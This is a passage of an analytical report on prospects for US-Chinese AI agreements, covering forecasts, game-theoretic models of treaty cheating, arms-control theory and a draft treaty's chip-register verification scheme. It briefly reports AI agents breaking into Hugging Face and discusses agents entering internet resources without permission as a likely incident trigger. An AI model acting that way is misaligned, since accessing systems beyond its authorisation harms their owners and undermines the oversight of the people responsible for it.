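Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important policy issue. All the respondents were based in the United States. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey ended just before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Respondents might have valued a warning channel more if they had been surveyed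 a few weeks later.

### The odds of a US-Chinese treaty

Probabilities for an actual agreement come mainly from Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers' forecasts against events. One question, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), is whether both countries will belong to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In the second half of 2025, forecasters gave a 17 percent chance by 2030, 26 percent by 2035 and 36 percent by 2040. A list of related questions from the same year, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, has figures one point lower for 2030 and 2035 and shows 22 forecasters.

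The words "controls or monitors" cover both weak and strong agreements. A treaty that both countries joined would count if it only made each government report its largest training runs, and it would also count if it capped those runs and sent inspectors. Forecasters gave 17 percent to the whole group, so if they are consistent, they must give less than that to an inspected cap. Nobody asked them about the cap separately, so how much less is unknown.

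In late 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 20 percent chance of a treaty by 2030. Their forecast fell to 19 percent by the middle of 2025 and 17 percent in late 2025. The shorter time left, rather than growing pessimism, can explain most of this decline. A 20 percent chance over slightly more than five years is equivalent to about 4 percent a year. At that yearly rate, the chance is 17 percent with a little over four years left, as in late 2025, and about 13 percent with three years left, as in December 2026. A forecaster who thinks the summits of 2026 made a treaty more likely should go higher than 13 percent, and one who thinks they showed the limits of what the US government will accept might go lower.

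Forecasters give much higher figures for a nearly identical question, whether the two countries will have signed such a treaty. In 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the probability at 26 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2035 and 50 percent by 2040. Some difference is reasonable because a government can sign a treaty and never ratify it, as both countries did with the nuclear test ban of 1996. But the forecasts have been too unstable to support a careful comparison. In early 2025, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* stood at 35 percent for 2030 and 59 percent for 2035, with 19 forecasters. The 2035 figure then fell 19 points within a year, while the number of forecasters rose to 26. The passage of time would explain only two or three points of that fall. The rest came from forecasters who changed their minds or from a few newcomers with different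 views.

About 20 forecasters and specialists made an older set of forecasts at a two-day workshop in 2023, run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. They gave a 16 percent chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring each to be open with the other about large training runs. Such a treaty would demand less than a cap, but it would still make both sides disclose something they prefer to hide. Participants gave an 8.5 percent chance that the US president would publicly oppose an AI race by 2025, and a 5 percent chance that China's leader would. They thought it as likely as not that, before 2027, three of the largest AI companies would jointly promise to hold back development or release.

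Workshop participants also put the chance of American restrictions on training compute by 2025 at 30 percent if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and at 10 percent otherwise. The definition of a moderate catastrophe was loose, covering any disaster that led a senior figure in a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the figures as fully authoritative. The 16 percent from 2023 and the similar figure from 2025 concern different treaties, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

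### National limits compared with international ones

Forecasters consider it far more likely that a government will act alone to restrict an AI model. In the panel's May and June 2026 survey wave, both the median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2028 and 75 percent by 2034, the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

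That is about three times the chance that Metaculus forecasters gave to a US-Chinese treaty by the same year. The ratio is only approximate because different people answered the two questions, but there are good reasons to expect a large gap. The panel's question only requires any one of three governments to act once against one product, whereas a treaty needs both rivals to agree and binds them for years. A government that blocks a dangerous model at home can also reverse the decision on its own the following month.

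Some of the panel's forecasters expected a restriction soon because Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that models had become dangerous enough to restrict. Others thought such restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

On 12 June, two days after the wave closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not settle the forecasting question, because the question covered only a model's first release, and Anthropic had already released both. A forecaster who foresaw that the government was ready to intervene would have received no credit. The treaty questions, by contrast, are worded too broadly. If the two countries signed a modest reporting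 agreement, a forecaster who expected no real limits could still turn out to be right.

### How accurate are forecasters on questions like these?

The best recent test of such forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, its organisers asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict developments in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

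However, individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Both rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A US-Chinese AI treaty is a rare event of this kind. Anyone who predicted each year that there would be no such treaty has been right so far, but the same prediction would be wrong in the year of the first treaty, when an accurate forecast would be most valuable.

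The median forecast of the tournament's participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. This is a reason to take a Metaculus median more seriously than any single expert's opinion. But the benefit comes from averaging out individual errors, so it is smaller for a group of 22 volunteers or five people in a workshop.

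The tournament's participants were worst at predicting AI itself. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and specialists 24.6 percent. Treaty forecasts depend partly on how fast AI advances, because faster progress gives governments more reason to fear AI and also more to gain from racing to develop it. Since the participants underestimated AI progress, they may also have misjudged the pressures on governments in the early 2030s, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

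These results do not directly test forecasts of AI diplomacy. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, energy technology and AI progress, and ran for about three years at most. The organisers found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about dangers later in the century. A good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a person is right about a treaty in 2035 or 2040.

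### What named experts expected from the 2026 talks

Specialists in US-Chinese relations know things that general forecasters don't, but they rarely attach numbers to their predictions. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. He said they saw AI as a winner-take-all race. By late September, the administration had agreed to a formal dialogue.

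Mehta was describing opinion at the time, not predicting September. Still, a position that looked firm in May gave way within five months. The reasoning behind it seems to have changed much less, since Trump said in November that whoever wins in AI wins.

Before the dialogue began, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, warned against expecting it to produce a treaty. It urged the two sides to share their worries about humans losing control of the most advanced models. After the September summit, Chris McGuire of CFR, formerly of the US National Security Council, suggested that its limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. At a panel discussion that VOA reported, he argued that the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

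The incident channel would then be close to the most the governments could agree on for now. McGuire still thought talks were worthwhile because they could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also expected no major breakthrough in November, but told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later ones. The two made nearly the same short-term forecast but drew different lessons from it, so a November without a major breakthrough could not show which of them was right about later years.

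Other experts focused on which incidents the governments would report through the channel. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's. Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought news of anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

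Triolo also thought each government would first need a system requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to tell each other. Evaluating frontier models domestically is a related obstacle, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. China has many agencies with an interest in AI but none with clear authority to evaluate the risks of these models, and the American evaluation system is voluntary and incomplete. The Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years and does not expect it to end in a single arms control treaty.

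Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had the most modest expectations, which countries could meet without agreeing on a common rule. Bresnick told VOA that the realistic aim was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system.

The Shenzhen meeting in November broadly matched these forecasts based on mutual distrust, except for the spoken understanding on military decisions. The experts in VOA's report had discussed warnings and exchanges about risk, but none had singled out a rule on military decisions as a likely result.

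The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, is more hopeful. It argues that governments could agree on an international threshold for the most powerful systems, as long as it covers only the gravest risks and they revise it as algorithms improve. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes this proposal and finds the strongest common ground in testing models for dangerous abilities before release. The argument is that a narrow rule threatens neither country's wider ambitions. But McGuire describes a race to build exactly these systems, so even a narrow rule could require both sides to give up a great deal. The Strategic Foresight Group also argues only that a threshold is achievable, and does not estimate how likely it is.

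### The forecasts in order of depth

The table below groups this evidence by type of agreement, from easiest to hardest. A treaty that controls or monitors development has its own row because it could either require reporting or set real limits.

| Kind of agreement | What experts and forecasters expect | What they have not estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | No forecast needed for the general case, since governments have signed several | Whether both the US and China will sign the next one |
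| Information and warnings | The channel exists; experts quoted by VOA expected modest progress | The chance that either government sends a warning |
| Rule on use | 61 percent of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents want arms control for AI weapons, which is a preference | The chance of a written US-Chinese rule |
| Common testing standard | Hopeful arguments, without odds | The chance that both countries accept the same tests |
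| Treaty that controls or monitors development | 16 to 17 percent by 2030, 25 to 26 percent by 2035 and 36 percent by 2040 (Metaculus, 2025) | How much of this is for reporting alone |
| Binding limit with inspection | Less likely than the row above; CFR asked about a similar treaty, without publishing a breakdown in its text | A probability for the US and China |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is very large. If the Metaculus figures are right, the probability of an inspected limit by 2030 is well below one in six. The same forecasters thought it more likely than not that the two countries would still have no treaty of any kind on AI development by 2040.

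Almost no numerical forecasts cover agreements more ambitious than a warning channel but less ambitious than a treaty, although diplomacy over the next few years will probably focus on these. One reason is that a forecasting question needs an outcome that outsiders can check. In 2022, IST and Metaculus began a project to estimate which confidence-building measures between the United States and China might succeed. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) includes forecasts on neural networks in nuclear command systems, military clashes and Chinese nuclear policy, but none on whether any agreement would succeed.

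Secrecy distorted even those forecasts. One participant thought there was a 60 percent chance that the United States would put a neural network into its nuclear command system by 2028, but only a 35 percent chance that the public would find out if it did. The question counted only what became public, so these estimates imply a forecast of 21 percent. Forecasters also argued at length over whether a deadly 2020 clash between Chinese and Indian troops met their definition of a Chinese incursion, because public sources disagreed about where it took place.

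The agreements of 2026 would cause the same problem, because the United States and China could use the incident channel, or break the military understanding, without outsiders finding out. It is much easier to check whether a treaty has been ratified, which may be why volunteers have forecast a distant treaty and not the smaller steps before it. Some of those steps would still leave public evidence, so forecasters could estimate, for example, how likely the two governments are to publish a common definition of a reportable incident by the end of 2027.

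## Why can rivals agree on some subjects and not on others?

Governments that distrust each other still follow common rules for air traffic and radio. The United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their missiles during an arms race but failed to limit many other weapons. Political scientists have several explanations for the difference, and each suggests which agreements on AI the United States and China are likely to reach.

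In 1982, the political scientist Arthur Stein argued that states make rules together to solve two kinds of problem. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) summarises his distinction and examples. In a coordination problem, every side wants to follow the same arrangement as the others, and none gains by leaving it. Air traffic conventions and common product standards are examples. In an enforcement problem, which Stein called a collaboration problem, all sides gain from a deal, but each gains more by cheating while the others comply. Stein's examples include the American and Soviet missile talks of the 1970s.

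### Two games: a warning channel and a development limit

Suppose states A and B have an incident channel and must decide which incidents to report. A narrow definition covers only threats to national security, and a broad one covers any case in which a developer loses control of an AI system. Each cell of the table gives the outcome's value to A, then to B, on an arbitrary scale.

| Incident channel | B uses the narrow definition | B uses the broad definition |
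|---|---|---|
| A uses the narrow definition | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses the broad definition | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the definitions differ, neither state benefits, because one may interpret the other's silence as concealment. Once both use the same definition, a state that switches alone reduces its own payoff to 0, so neither needs inspectors or threats to make the other comply. They may still argue about which definition to use, since A prefers the narrow one and B the broad one.

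In practice, a channel for reporting accidents also has a small enforcement problem, because a government can hide an accident to save face, but the problem is much larger for a limit on AI development.

| Development limit | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by cheating, whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B complies, and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. B is in the same position, so if they decide separately, both cheat and get 1, although both would get 3 if they both complied. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

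The second table assumes that both governments would rather accept a mutual limit than race. A government that expects to win might value the race at 4 instead of 1. Inspections could not produce a deal in that case, because the government would not want one even if its rival were certain to comply. Researchers call this deadlock. Trump's remark in November that "whoever wins SI wins" suggests the United States may be closer to deadlock than to the prisoner's dilemma, though a frightening accident could change that.

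### How likely must detection be?

In a single round of the development game, a state always does better by cheating. But rivals deal with each other for years, and a state that values a deal may comply to keep it. Suppose that A and B play the game repeatedly, and that if one discovers the other cheating, the deal ends and both race in every later round.

Let T be a state's payoff in a round when it cheats and its rival complies, R its payoff when both comply, and P its payoff when both race. Let d be the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

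Cheating for one round brings an immediate gain of T − R. If the other side finds out, the cheater gets P instead of R in every later round, so it loses R − P each time. The loss in the next round counts for d times its value, the loss in the round after that for d², and so on. The sum d + d² + d³ + ... equals d/(1 − d), so a cheater who is discovered loses (R − P) × d/(1 − d) in total.

The cheater pays that cost only if the other side detects the breach. Let q be the chance of detection in each round. Compliance pays if the expected cost of cheating is at least as large as the gain:

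q × (R − P) × d/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

Dividing both sides by everything that multiplies q gives the lowest detection rate that can hold the deal together:

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P))

A cheater who escapes detection faces the same choice in the next round, so if cheating once is not worthwhile, cheating repeatedly is not worthwhile either.

With the payoffs from the table and d at 0.9, a cheater who is caught loses 2 × 9 = 18 over later rounds. If T is 5, cheating gains 2, so a detection rate of 2/18, or 11 percent, is enough to deter it. If T is 20, the gain is 17 and the rate must be 94 percent. At 21, detection must be certain, and above 21 no detection rate is enough, because the cheater gains more in one round than it can lose afterwards.

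For AI, T depends on what a state could achieve with a secretly trained model. If the model brought only a few months of commercial advantage, even patchy monitoring might deter cheating. If it greatly accelerated the cheater's later research, T could be too high for any monitoring to offset. Experts disagree about which is more likely, and nobody has measured T, so the formula can't give a real detection target.

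The weight on the future, d, matters just as much. It reflects a government's patience and its confidence that the deal will still exist and matter in the next round. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the detection rate needed at T = 5 rises from 11 to 25 percent, and no monitoring can sustain a deal once T exceeds 11. Fast technical progress could lower d, because a government may doubt that a limit written this year will matter much in five years.

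The victim's payoff, 0 in the table, does not appear in the formula. It does not affect the temptation to cheat, but it does affect whether a cautious government signs. A state that feared a permanent defeat might refuse a deal that its rival would probably have kept.

### Speed of detection

The ceiling of 21 exists because a cheater keeps a full round's gain even when the other side catches it. Fearon instead assumes that a cheater collects its gains gradually until its rival notices and responds. With the same payoffs and a discount of 10 percent a year, Fearon's condition allows the rival almost seven years to notice and respond if cheating yields 5 a year, about 13 months if it yields 20, and about five months if it yields 50. This version has no ceiling, because a cheater caught quickly enough gains almost nothing. Continuous checks on a data centre might therefore sustain a limit that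 a yearly audit could not.

Both versions assume that discovery returns the two states to equal positions. But after a secret training run, the cheater could keep a copy of the model and start the new race ahead. If racing were then worth 2 to the cheater instead of 1, it would lose only 9 if discovered. The detection rate needed at T = 5 would double to 22 percent, and the ceiling would fall to 12.

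### High compliance and shallow promises

States keep most of their treaties, usually without threat of punishment. Some scholars concluded that enforcement matters little, and that most breaches result from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that governments choose which treaties to write. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses far less than before but makes no more mistakes, which may be because it switched to easier music.

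In the main example, two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff without a deal. A promise to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if a cheater faces two rounds of retaliation. With larger cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so the punishment must last longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Downs and colleagues found a similar pattern in arms control. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. The second would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Later treaties made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, which seems to count against the argument. But the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so it is hard to know how many weapons it would have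 kept without the treaties. Trade is a cleaner comparison. When governments agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also removed the accused country's power to veto a ruling against it.

Most agreements on AI fit this pattern. Governments can easily comply with the Bletchley Declaration because it requires so little that it is hard to say what would breach it. If the United States and China use the incident channel faithfully for five years, that will be weak evidence that they would obey a cap on training.

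The argument explains refusals less well. It implies that shallow promises should be easy to make, yet the United States rejected the Paris statement and voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel. The Trump administration's dislike of global governance explains these refusals better than fear of being cheated does.

Fearon suggests another way to test the argument. If fear of cheating were the only thing keeping governments from a valuable deal, their leaders should regret the lack of a deal and look hard for better ways to check on each other. In September, however, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That suggests deadlock or a dispute over terms more than a problem of enforcement.

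### Lasting deals and hard bargaining

Fearon also rejects classifying agreements as either coordination or enforcement problems, because nearly every agreement involves both. States must first settle on one of many possible deals and then enforce it. When states care about the distant future, a deal is easier to enforce because the threat of losing it deters cheating. But it is also harder to reach, because each state expects to live with the terms for longer and so has more reason to hold out for better ones.

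Fearon models the bargaining as a contest in which two states wait for each other to concede, and both are worse off until they agree. In one example, a state gains 20 percent more from its preferred deal than from its rival's. If leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year, the average wait in the least efficient case is one year. If they discount it by 2 percent, the same formula gives five years. More patient governments therefore take longer to reach a deal, although they would be better at keeping it.

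In 1955, for example, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He called the resulting bargaining strength "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". The Eisenhower administration accepted an expensive arms race partly because it expected better terms later.

The United States and China could reason the same way about AI. The United States would prefer a cap that preserves its present lead, while China would prefer one that lets it catch up to a common ceiling. The United States can also hope that chip controls will widen its lead, and China can hope that its own chip industry will close the gap. As long as both expect their positions to improve, neither has much reason to settle now.

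Lopsided terms would also make a cap harder to enforce, because China would be most tempted to break the version that the United States would find easiest to accept. Suppose that a cap preserved the American lead, so that China's payoff from mutual compliance was 2 instead of 3. With the other payoffs unchanged, the detection rate needed to keep China in the deal would rise from 11 to 33 percent.

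A limit that lasted only a year or two would be easier to negotiate, because less would depend on its terms, but each side would also have less to lose by cheating. If d were 0.5, a deal could survive at T = 5 only if cheating were certain to be detected. Making the limit renewable could soften this trade-off, but if both sides expected renewal, they would again have reason to bargain hard over the first version.

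The incident channel fits Fearon's argument well. The two governments agreed on it quickly, perhaps because either could abandon it with little loss, and they put off defining an incident, a question on which their interests may differ. But Downs and colleagues would also expect quick agreement on such a shallow promise, so the channel does not show which argument is better.

### Inspections that reveal too much

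Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments often can't safely allow the inspections that would ease fears of cheating. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it learned than keep the deal. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions.

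Fearon quotes Khrushchev making the same point. "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese," Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman, who had denied that the United States would use inspections to spy.

When inspections carry no such risk, Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. In their model, perfect monitoring reveals cheating as soon as it starts. The other side may respond slowly, but no more slowly than it would have without a deal, so the deal does not leave it weaker. The ceiling of 21 comes from a different assumption, that even a cheater who is certain to be caught keeps a full round's gain.

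They test the argument on three periods of rivalry that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to military production. Inspectors might have caught such a switch, but Britain feared they would also discover how few supplies its own forces had.

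Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so a search thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have revealed how to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal fewer secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors could visit any Soviet missile site at any time, but then realised it could not accept such visits itself. Later in the decade, the two sides agreed on much narrower access, including a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The treaty that followed eliminated all their land-based intermediate-range missiles.

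A training limit could face the same difficulty. A data centre may hold a company's training methods, its customers' data and its unreleased models, and some data centres may also do military work. An inspector who counts chips might learn how the operator protects all of this. Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse in more secretive states, which suggests that China would have more to fear from inspections. American companies would also have plenty to fear, because their models are more advanced.

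Better monitoring technology does not necessarily make agreement easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can collect and sort far more information for monitoring an arms agreement, but states can also use that information for espionage. A new tool makes a deal easier only if it helps monitors more than it helps spies. Whether anyone can build such a tool for AI agreements is a question about verification methods.

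The human-control promises do not fit this argument well. Neither government can see inside the other's nuclear command system, and neither would let inspectors in, yet both made the 2024 promise. The argument still holds if neither side wanted to hand the decision to a machine, because there would be no temptation to monitor. That is less plausible for the Shenzhen understanding on major military operations, since an army that lets software decide might act faster than its enemy. The understanding may have been possible only because it has no text and no checks.

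### Military and civilian uses that look alike

Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors must look more closely when a weapon resembles a civilian product, and that they learn more secrets when the weapon sits among other sensitive activities. Later research on dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses, treats these as separate obstacles: how hard it is to tell the uses apart, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy.

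Limits are easiest to agree on when the military version of a technology is easy to tell apart from the civilian one and the technology has few uses. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. But nuclear work is confined to a small number of sites, so governments can tolerate intrusive inspections without exposing the rest of their economy. Warships are easy to recognise, but inspecting shipyards could reveal many other secrets, so governments have relied on spies and satellites or allowed only restricted visits. Drones and cyber weapons present both problems, and states have hardly managed to limit them at all.

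A technology can also become easier to control. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s, military missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open pads, and the first SALT agreement limited the missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement. The move to silos and the improvement in satellites happened in the same decade, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

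AI appears to belong with drones and cyber weapons. The same model can find security holes for a bank that wants to fix them or for an army that wants to exploit them, and companies use such models in almost every industry. A drone that chooses its own targets can look identical to one that a soldier controls, because only their software differs. A ban on military uses of AI would therefore require inspectors to examine much civilian activity and judge what each system was for.

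A cap on training compute partly avoids this problem, because it would apply equally to a chatbot company and an army. Inspectors would need to know only whether someone had exceeded the cap, not what the model was for. They might have to distinguish training from running finished models, but that is a narrower question. However, the cap would also restrict civilian products that both governments want, so it would require them to give up more and be harder to negotiate.

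States have made more progress on autonomous weapons than we would expect from this argument. These weapons are among the hardest to tell apart from permitted ones, yet the states at the Geneva talks agreed in November to work on an instrument. They have not yet accepted any limits. If the talks produce a binding instrument that major military powers join, that would be important evidence against the argument.

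### Which safety research could rivals share?

Governments could also work together on the methods an agreement would need. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research: ways to verify claims about AI systems, shared protocols and best practices, common infrastructure, and methods for evaluating models.

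For each area, the researchers considered whether cooperation might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a rival the chance to do harm. A partner could, for example, hide a back door in software that both sides use. The researchers relied on their judgment and on examples from other technologies, not on experiments. They also compared only the risks, so cooperation in a high-risk area might still be worthwhile if the benefits were large enough.

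Verification research did well because proving a claim about a model need not improve the model. For example, a rival learns little about how to train a better system from a method that confirms how much compute a developer used. Cooperation is still risky, because designing checks that work inside chips may require detailed knowledge of the hardware, and a partner might build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

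Shared protocols also did well, because they mostly record what both sides already know and don't give either side access to the other's systems. They include standards for securing models against theft and a common definition of an AI incident. The US-Chinese channel still has no public definition of this kind. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often try to write standards that favour their own industries.

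Infrastructure was judged less suitable for cooperation because it has many uses. A computing cluster that two countries built for safety research could also be used to train harmful systems. Simple testing software carries less risk, and the safety institutes of several countries have already used tools that Britain and Singapore developed.

Rivals find it difficult to agree on evaluation because sharing test methods can give away useful information. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers try to draw out its best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to make its own models more capable. For example, telling models to reason step by step once improved their results on many tasks. Tests of cyberattack skills may also reveal what a government knows about weaknesses in its own networks. Tests for false or biased answers reveal much less, as does basic research on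 how to make evaluations reliable.

Countries have shared safety technology with enemies before. In the early 1960s, the United States explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

The two governments have not followed the order that Bucknall and colleagues suggest. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices for testing models, which combines one of the safer areas with one of the riskier ones. The summit announcements did not include joint research on verification, although it would carry less risk and help with almost any deeper agreement. A government in deadlock would have little reason to pursue this research, because better verification would remove a convenient argument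 against limits.

### Predictions for six subjects

The table below applies the four arguments to six subjects. All four suggest that training limits should be very hard to agree on, and no government has accepted one, so this subject doesn't help in choosing between the arguments. Subjects where an argument doesn't match the record are more informative.

Neither government wants terrorists to use AI to build a biological weapon, and neither would gain much by secretly helping them. Bucknall and colleagues mention that the two countries have previously agreed to act together against criminals who launder money through cryptocurrency. Yet they have announced no dedicated agreement on terrorist use of AI. One possible reason is that sharing warnings would be simple but would achieve little on its own. A stronger rule might stop developers from publishing powerful models for anyone to download,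 but this would hurt some companies far more than others, and the governments would dispute the terms despite their shared interest.

| Subject | Depth (Downs and colleagues) | Bargaining (Fearon) | Inspection (Coe and Vaynman) | Dual use | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Easy, if neither side wants to automate the decision | Easy, with little to divide | Very hard if either side wants proof | Few civilian uses, but hidden software | Both governments made an unverified promise in 2024. Conflict with the inspection argument, unless neither is tempted to cheat |
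| Incident warnings | Easy if narrow, harder if broad | Quick to start, slower to define | Easy if narrow; broad reports expose laboratories | Little effect, since the channel bans nothing | Agreed in September 2026, with no public definition. No conflict |
| Terrorist misuse | Easy for warnings, hard for limits on publishing models | Easy for warnings, hard for limits on publishing models | Easy unless warnings reveal intelligence sources | Hard, since researchers and attackers can use the same model | No dedicated US-Chinese agreement. Conflict with the ease of agreeing on warnings |
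| Testing standards | Harder once a result can block a product | Hard, since lasting standards may favour one side | Easier for general methods than for weapons or cyber tests | Hard, since the same ability can serve both uses | Bessent expected an exchange of practices; no common standard. No conflict |
| Autonomous weapons | Hard for armies that want them | Hard, since military powers would give up more | Hard, since inspectors would need to see weapons software | Among the hardest | 128 states agreed to talks until 2028, without any limit so far. Partial conflict with the dual-use argument |
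| Training limits | Among the hardest | Hard, since the US and China would want different caps | Hard unless inspectors can measure compute and see little else | Easier than a ban on military use, but costly to the economy | No government has accepted one. No conflict |

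## Could a limit on AI development be verified?

Inspectors could probably check a cap on very large training runs with existing methods if governments let them into data centres. They would have much more trouble monitoring small sites, the use of finished models, and research that lets developers train equally capable models with less computation. That research is the most serious problem because it weakens a fixed cap every year.

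The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that shows what verification would involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the growth of AI abilities, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for such a treaty yet, and describe many of their numbers as guesses that negotiators would revise.

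### What the draft would limit

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of a finished model, including any model that predates the treaty, could not exceed 10²³ FLOP. Developers would need permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

Developers already train models with more compute than these limits would allow. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ban's threshold. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

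If a training run needed permission, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Either government could therefore block a medium-sized project in any member state, including one by a European company with no connection to either country.

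The United States and China would also be the first members of the Executive Council, which would run the treaty. Every council decision would need consensus. A technical body would keep the records and coordinate inspections. Its director could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

### What an inspector would count

Verification would begin with a register of chips. Within 120 days, each government would register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each chip's type, location and, where possible, serial number, and how the chips are connected. Governments would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

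An inspector who checks the machines in a building against the register learns the most computing the site could do. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a figure they call optimistic. At that rate, a site with 1,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. Nearly every registered site could therefore break the ban, and counting chips can't show whether any has.

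Inspectors could monitor what the chips are doing by measuring power use, heat and network traffic, installing tamper-proof cameras, and asking the operator to declare each job. They could then repeat some of the declared jobs to see whether they get the same result. Training with current methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables at sites not permitted to train models.

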